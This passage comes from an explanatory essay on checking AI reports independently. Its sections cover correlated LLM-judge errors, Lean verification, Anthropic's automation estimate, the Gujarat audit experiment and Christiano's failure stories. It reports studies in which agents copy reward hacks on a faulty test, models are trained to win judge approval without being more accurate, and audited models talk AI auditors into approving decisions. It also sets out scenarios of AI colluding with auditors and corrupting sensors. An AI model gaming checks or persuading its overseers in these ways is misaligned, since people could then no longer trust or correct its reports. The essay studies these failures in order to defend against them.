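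Sunkavalli also showed the effect of ignoring the test. For the six AI judges, the study constructed three anchors with known contamination of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The method estimated 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, so a clean anchor appeared almost entirely contaminated and one estimate was an impossible correlation above 1. Adjusting each judge using the known right answers brought the estimates to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56. But a company that had those answers wouldn't need the method, and even with them the uncertainty was too large to distinguish the 0.4 anchor from a clean one.

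Passing the test wouldn't be enough either. If all the judges use one prompt template, it can add another shared error that comparisons within the panel can't isolate, and Sunkavalli advises against using the method on such panels at all. Most companies would probably use one template for all their judges. For now, preventing contamination makes more sense than estimating it. The company can record who produced each reference answer, which tools they used and what they saw before answering. It can also have a second lawyer read some of the same contracts on paper.

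### Proof checking and OpenAI's mathematics papers

Mathematics has the best mechanical check available. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer can then check every step. The checker applies fixed rules of logic, so it can't accept a faulty argument for being persuasive, as a language model might.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of papers by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The papers addressed 372 open problems and fully solved 63% of them, and 42% came with a complete certificate in the proof checker Lean, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog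 for mathematicians who use Lean.

The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but it can't confirm that this statement is the theorem described in the paper. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a version that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A more worrying mistake is to accidentally add conditions that no number satisfies, because the statement is then vacuously true and Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

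Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By Xena's count in November, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results (13%) didn't state the paper's main theorem, so having Lean code doesn't mean that a paper's main theorem has been checked. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, which Xena still considers impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and Xena has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

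A proof checker greatly reduces how much people have to read. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena reports that checking it required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The theorem's statement takes only a couple of lines, which any mathematician who knows Lean can read. Other statements take more work to check. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions a person would have to check, and Xena reports that its author had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

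Xena suggests that the strongest evidence for those definitions is that the proof works. I think this argument is reasonable, although it sounds circular. The theorem lists every group of a certain kind, so a badly defined entry would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. The argument is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because the theorem might then be true for the wrong reason.

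Even a proof checker can have faults. Lean had a bug in 2026 that affected the soundness of its checker, and Xena warns that there could be others. An important result is worth checking with a second checker that other people wrote.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own automation

Independent evidence is harder to find for a judgement about how people work. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

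A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led", one step below full autonomy, means that AI does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. No work reached full autonomy.

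Claude did part of the work, gathered the evidence about who did what, and rated that evidence. The rater was a separate model, but it may miss the same things as the first. Suppose an engineer rejects three approaches in a conversation and then asks Claude to carry out the fourth. If the records contain only Claude's finished code, both models could conclude that Claude led the task. The records could also understate Claude's role if engineers write up work as their own when Claude did most of it.

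A good independent check would have people rate a random sample of the tasks. The raters would be the engineers who did the tasks and outside reviewers with the original records, and neither group would see Claude's evidence or ratings. With 300 tasks, the human ratings alone would be enough to estimate the share of tasks Claude led, give or take about 5 percentage points, and combining them with Claude's ratings could narrow that margin. Engineers may remember their own role as larger than it was, so a second test that doesn't rely on their memory would help. Reviewers could take some tasks that Claude supposedly led, give Claude only the original instruction, and see how much it completes without further guidance.

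Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor measures such as this one, with access similar to that of its internal risk assessors. Staff from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, have already spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

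METR's result makes it more believable that Claude does a large share of the work, but it measures something else. Claude could lead 26% of tasks and barely speed up progress if those tasks were minor, or lead far fewer and speed it up a lot. METR's staff also formed their own view of the evidence, which is the main benefit of an outside reader. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

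Outside reviewers can still depend on the developer for their evidence. METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the published report, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose this and publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check how it reached them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. If Claude helped with the analysis, some of its errors could have entered the outside assessment. The planned evaluators could avoid both problems by choosing the tasks themselves and reading a sample of the original records without AI help.

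## When the system being checked can influence the check

The shared errors described so far have been accidents. But companies tend to keep AI systems whose reports pass the checks, and developers may train a system to pass them. Both practices favour errors the checkers miss, even if nobody means to deceive anyone. The reporting system may also be able to argue with its checkers, and its owner may choose and pay them.

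### Searching for a report that passes

Suppose the reporting agent drafts 100 versions of the quarterly sales report and submits the one that a panel of AI checkers scores highest. Each score is the version's true quality plus the checkers' average error, so the winner is likely to be a version that the checkers overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much they overrate it on average:

expected overstatement of the chosen report ≤ √(2v log K)

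K is the number of versions, log is the natural logarithm, and v bounds the variance of the checkers' average error. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. It excludes any overrating that is equal across all versions, because that doesn't affect which version wins.

The proof is short. For any positive number λ, e^(λ × largest error) can't exceed the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K versions, and the bell-curve assumption limits the average of each term to e^(λ²v/2). Averaging, taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

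expected largest error ≤ (log K) / λ + λv / 2

The right side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The chosen version's error can't exceed the largest error, so the same bound applies to it.

The value of v comes from the earlier formula for the variance of an average. The table gives the bound for 100 versions when each checker's error has a variance of 1, so the bound is in units of one checker's typical error.

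| Checkers | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.9 |

If one checker's scores are typically off by 5 points out of 100, nine independent checkers would overrate the winner by at most about 5 points on average. Nine related checkers could overrate it by about 10, and adding more of them would barely reduce that.

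The bound grows slowly with the amount of searching, rising by only 41% when the number of versions goes from 100 to 10,000. But K should include every attempt that somebody compared by score, and many of those happen before the agent writes anything. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) points out that teams choose prompts, agents and models by their evaluator scores. A team that tries 20 prompts on five models has already made 100 attempts.

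The overstatement is usually well below the bound, because some versions win by being good. In Afrin and Shihab's 120 simulated settings, it never exceeded 56% of the bound. However, correlation between the checkers' errors matters even more when the versions differ in quality. If the versions' true quality varies as much as one checker's errors, and both follow a bell curve, nine independent checkers overrate the winner by about 0.26 on average. If the checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, they overrate it by about 0.97.

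Afrin and Shihab also tested real judges on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a very small model. The test was hard because only 3% of the answers were right, and only 37% of the problems had at least one right answer. Choosing answers by the average score of five judges gave a right answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Averaging clearly reduced the overstatement, but none of the more sophisticated ways of combining the scores reliably picked better answers.

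### Training a system to pass

Selection can only choose among the reports a system already produces, whereas training changes what it produces. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a small model to write answers that would win approval from an AI judge with no answer key. The judge's approval rose by 14 percentage points, but accuracy stayed flat. When the researchers rewarded the same model for matching the known answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy did not widen.

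The training also fooled judges that had played no part in it. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a judge from one other model family, and from 76% to 92% for a judge from another. A larger judge from the trained model's own family accepted 77%. So if a system was trained against one developer's checker, a company can't assume that another developer's checker is an independent test of it. The effect was weaker with a stricter judge, a Llama model that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for the Qwen model in the main experiment.

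An optimiser can exploit a weakness in a judge without being directed to it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automated process for improving an agent that did this when the judge gave higher scores for certain keywords, though nothing in the process had pointed to them. Copying the judge's vocabulary was an easier way to raise the score than being more precise.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that an exploit tied to one answer worked only on the training questions, while one tied to a form of answer carried over to new questions. The kitchen equipment company's reporting agent would do limited damage if it learned to get claims about one distributor past its checker, but if it learned that a confident sentence about "final delivery" always passes, it could use one in every contract. The study also found that when all the judges shared a doubt, the model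 learned to refuse to answer, and using a jury of judges didn't remove the effect.

One defence is to make the judge write its own answer before it reads the system's, just as the reconciling agent could calculate sales before it sees the $50 million. *Commit-first LLM judging* tested this and found that the judge's own ability limits how well the defence works. On a task the judge couldn't solve, committing first made the results worse in both runs. In one run, the selected answers were exactly as accurate as the judge's own.

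### Talking the auditor round

Goldman thought a second expert could add evidence by raising objections and agreeing only after those objections fail. That works only if the expert doesn't drop an objection that still stands. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether an AI auditor will drop such objections after hearing the audited model's side.

The experiment used 150 borderline cases about purchasing, access to restricted systems, and the disclosure of an AI model's weaknesses. In each case, one model (the actor) defended a decision with some valid evidence, but not enough to meet the written policy. A second model (the auditor) gave a private verdict. In most versions the actor then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

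In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall test but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The policy required the actor to disclose this weakness or have an approved plan to deal with it. The auditor noticed the gap, and the actor conceded part of the point but argued that certifying the model with a disclosure and testing it further later would be reasonable. Under such pressure, an auditor sometimes turns its objection into a caveat and approves the decision.

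In 12% of cases, the auditor changed its verdict to approval although the actor had supplied no new valid evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation in place of evidence lowered this to 4%. The remaining failures were all in the disclosure cases, especially where the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so knew which objection to answer. When the actor could not reply, the auditor approved none of 25 unsupported decisions.

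These numbers are small. By the 3/n rule, no failures in 25 cases shows only that the true rate is probably below about 12%, which is the rate the experiment found with replies. The cases were also deliberately borderline, so the rate would presumably be lower in routine work. The experiment shows that an auditor can find a problem and still give approval, which a test of detection alone would miss.

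The author proposes a rule for such cases. If the auditor objects that a required fact has no support, the verdict can't change to approval until the actor supplies valid evidence of that fact, or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. The author considers this very strict, because a good argument can change what the same facts mean. The strictness is probably worth it for the sales check, because whether a distributor can return ovens depends on a signed document, and the reporting agent's explanation of why returns are unlikely can't replace that document. The company could save the auditor's first verdict and have a person read every case in which the auditor later withdrew a requirement.

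### Who appoints and pays the checker

An auditor who faces no self-review threat can still depend on the client for work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how this arrangement affected the reports and tested a remedy on 473 plants.

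Under the existing system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than the required measurements cost. Some auditors apparently didn't take them. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boilers, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

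The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits with how the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

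Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest firms. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no randomised comparison for the bonus alone. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

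Not all of this applies to AI checkers. A flat fee has no effect on a model, but it could influence the vendor that sells the model. A vendor whose checker raises many objections may lose customers to a more lenient rival, and the vendor can adjust the checker without customers noticing. The board, rather than the finance team whose figures are under review, should therefore choose and pay for the checker.

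Random assignment would stop the finance team from trying several checkers and keeping the one that passes the most reports. It would also make it harder to fit the reporting agent to a particular checker. It wouldn't help with errors that every checker in the pool shares, and the transferred errors in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* suggest there could be many.

The repeat measurements transfer best to AI checking because they provide an independent reference and work the same way whatever the auditor's motives. A lawyer could reread a random fifth of the contracts the AI checker has judged. As an equivalent of the bonus, developers could reward the reporting agent for matching the lawyer's findings rather than for passing the checker. But neither agent should know in advance which contracts the lawyer will read. Gujarat's plants knew when their ordinary audits would happen, so they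 could run their pollution controls that day.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When one agent passes a check, other agents can also learn what passes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the test, and Vaid counted such code as cheating.

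| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, plus a sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read them, and a third of those agents cheated despite the rejections. One explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission, and they often mentioned acceptance in their written reasoning. The other is that the record gave them working code for a problem they couldn't pass honestly. The second explanation fits the rejected cheats better, but agents cheated much more often when the record showed accepted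 cheats, which suggests that permission matters too.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating didn't always carry over to later problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem.

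About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The tasks were all programming problems, although the accounting agents that forced their balances to match did something similar. AI readers helped to decide what counted as cheating, but only after a fixed program had flagged the code, so the count didn't rest on their judgement alone.

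For a company, the main consequence is that an error correlation measured on separate agents can be far too low once the agents share a record. Suppose two agents working separately each cheat on 7% of tasks, and both cheat on about 0.5%. If the second agent instead always reads the first one's accepted work and copies 94% of its cheats, both cheat on 6.6%. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but the experiments didn't test this.

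### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what might happen if this kind of pressure shaped most of an economy. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints. In his scenario, AI trained by trial and error would get very good at improving such measures, which would gradually stop reflecting reality.

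People would notice some of these failures and fix the measures. But as the systems became more complex, people would have to delegate the fixing to AI as well, and that AI would pursue a measurable target of its own. The second half of the story concerns AI systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour gets them more of it. Only other AI systems could detect them, and those would come from the same kind of training.

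*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, from 2021, describes the checks in more detail. Early on, an AI-run factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report that doesn't correspond to any revenue. In response, people sensibly penalise systems whenever someone later corrects an audit, add cameras and sensors, and "audit the auditors". This works as long as somebody eventually learns the truth, because a system then does best by avoiding anything that would look bad later.

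Then the world becomes too complicated for people to follow. Machines build the factories, the sensors and the networks that carry the sensors' data. When people investigate a worrying claim, some AI auditors say there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one that "they just can't demonstrate in a way we'd understand". In the end the machines disable or corrupt the sensors, and every report looks perfect even though people are dead or powerless.

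| Step in the stories | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Systems improve a score without improving what it measures | Strong, from AI judges and Gujarat's human auditors |
| Checkers from different developers accept the same faults | Strong in tests, mostly of older or smaller models |
| The audited system persuades its auditor | One small experiment |
| Bad practices spread between agents | Good for programming tasks, untested for financial reports |
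| AI-run repairs to the measures face the same pressure | A reasonable inference from the steps above |
| People lose the means to find out for themselves | Conjecture |
| Machines corrupt the sensors to keep reports looking good | Conjecture |

Much depends on whether people can still check reports for themselves. As long as someone can count the ovens in a distributor's warehouse, a false report risks exposure, and developers can train systems on the corrected figure. The proof about finite simple groups gives a small hint of how people could lose that ability, since apparently nobody had carefully checked the definitions behind it, although people could still read them.

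Christiano doesn't present either story as a forecast. The 2021 story assumes that making AI do what people intend is harder than he expects, and it ends worse than he expects. He also thought slower progress would make the scenario much less frightening, because people would have more time to solve the problems. In the discussion under the 2019 post, he wrote that his median outcome was that people would avoid catastrophe.

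### Systems that gain by exposing one another

The strongest reply to these stories is that AI systems won't all be on the same side. A commenter on *What failure looks like* argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to police each other. World leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Another commenter answered that coordination may not be necessary, since many Chinese military commanders became warlords at about the same time in the early twentieth century. The first commenter thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

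The argument is more convincing for an ordinary company. Suppose the kitchen equipment company offers a rival vendor 5% of any overstatement that its AI can prove, so finding the $4 million would earn $200,000. This rewards the vendor's system for disagreeing with the report, unlike a checker that developers have tuned to avoid false alarms. Extra searching now helps the company too, because each attempt is another chance to find a real error. The lawyer has to read only the clauses that the rival quotes, instead of 2,000 contracts.

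This arrangement still misses errors that the rival shares. The company must also pay only for errors that a person or another external anchor confirms, and perhaps charge for false alarms. Otherwise the rival would act like Christiano's sceptical auditors, who always find a problem.

Competition can also make checks less reliable. Gujarat's auditors competed for the plants' business, and a reputation for leniency helped them win it. The experiment improved their reports partly by removing that competition. Rival AI systems will expose errors only if the people who reward them want the errors found.

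There is little evidence yet that agents police each other outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no sign that any agent in one recent incident tried to report or stop the others, possibly because the agents that found the shared message board were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's results are more encouraging because models differed in their willingness to cheat and honest warnings often worked. But most of the benefit disappeared once the record marked the cheat as accepted, so a rival's objection needs to reach someone who can stop the report before it passes.
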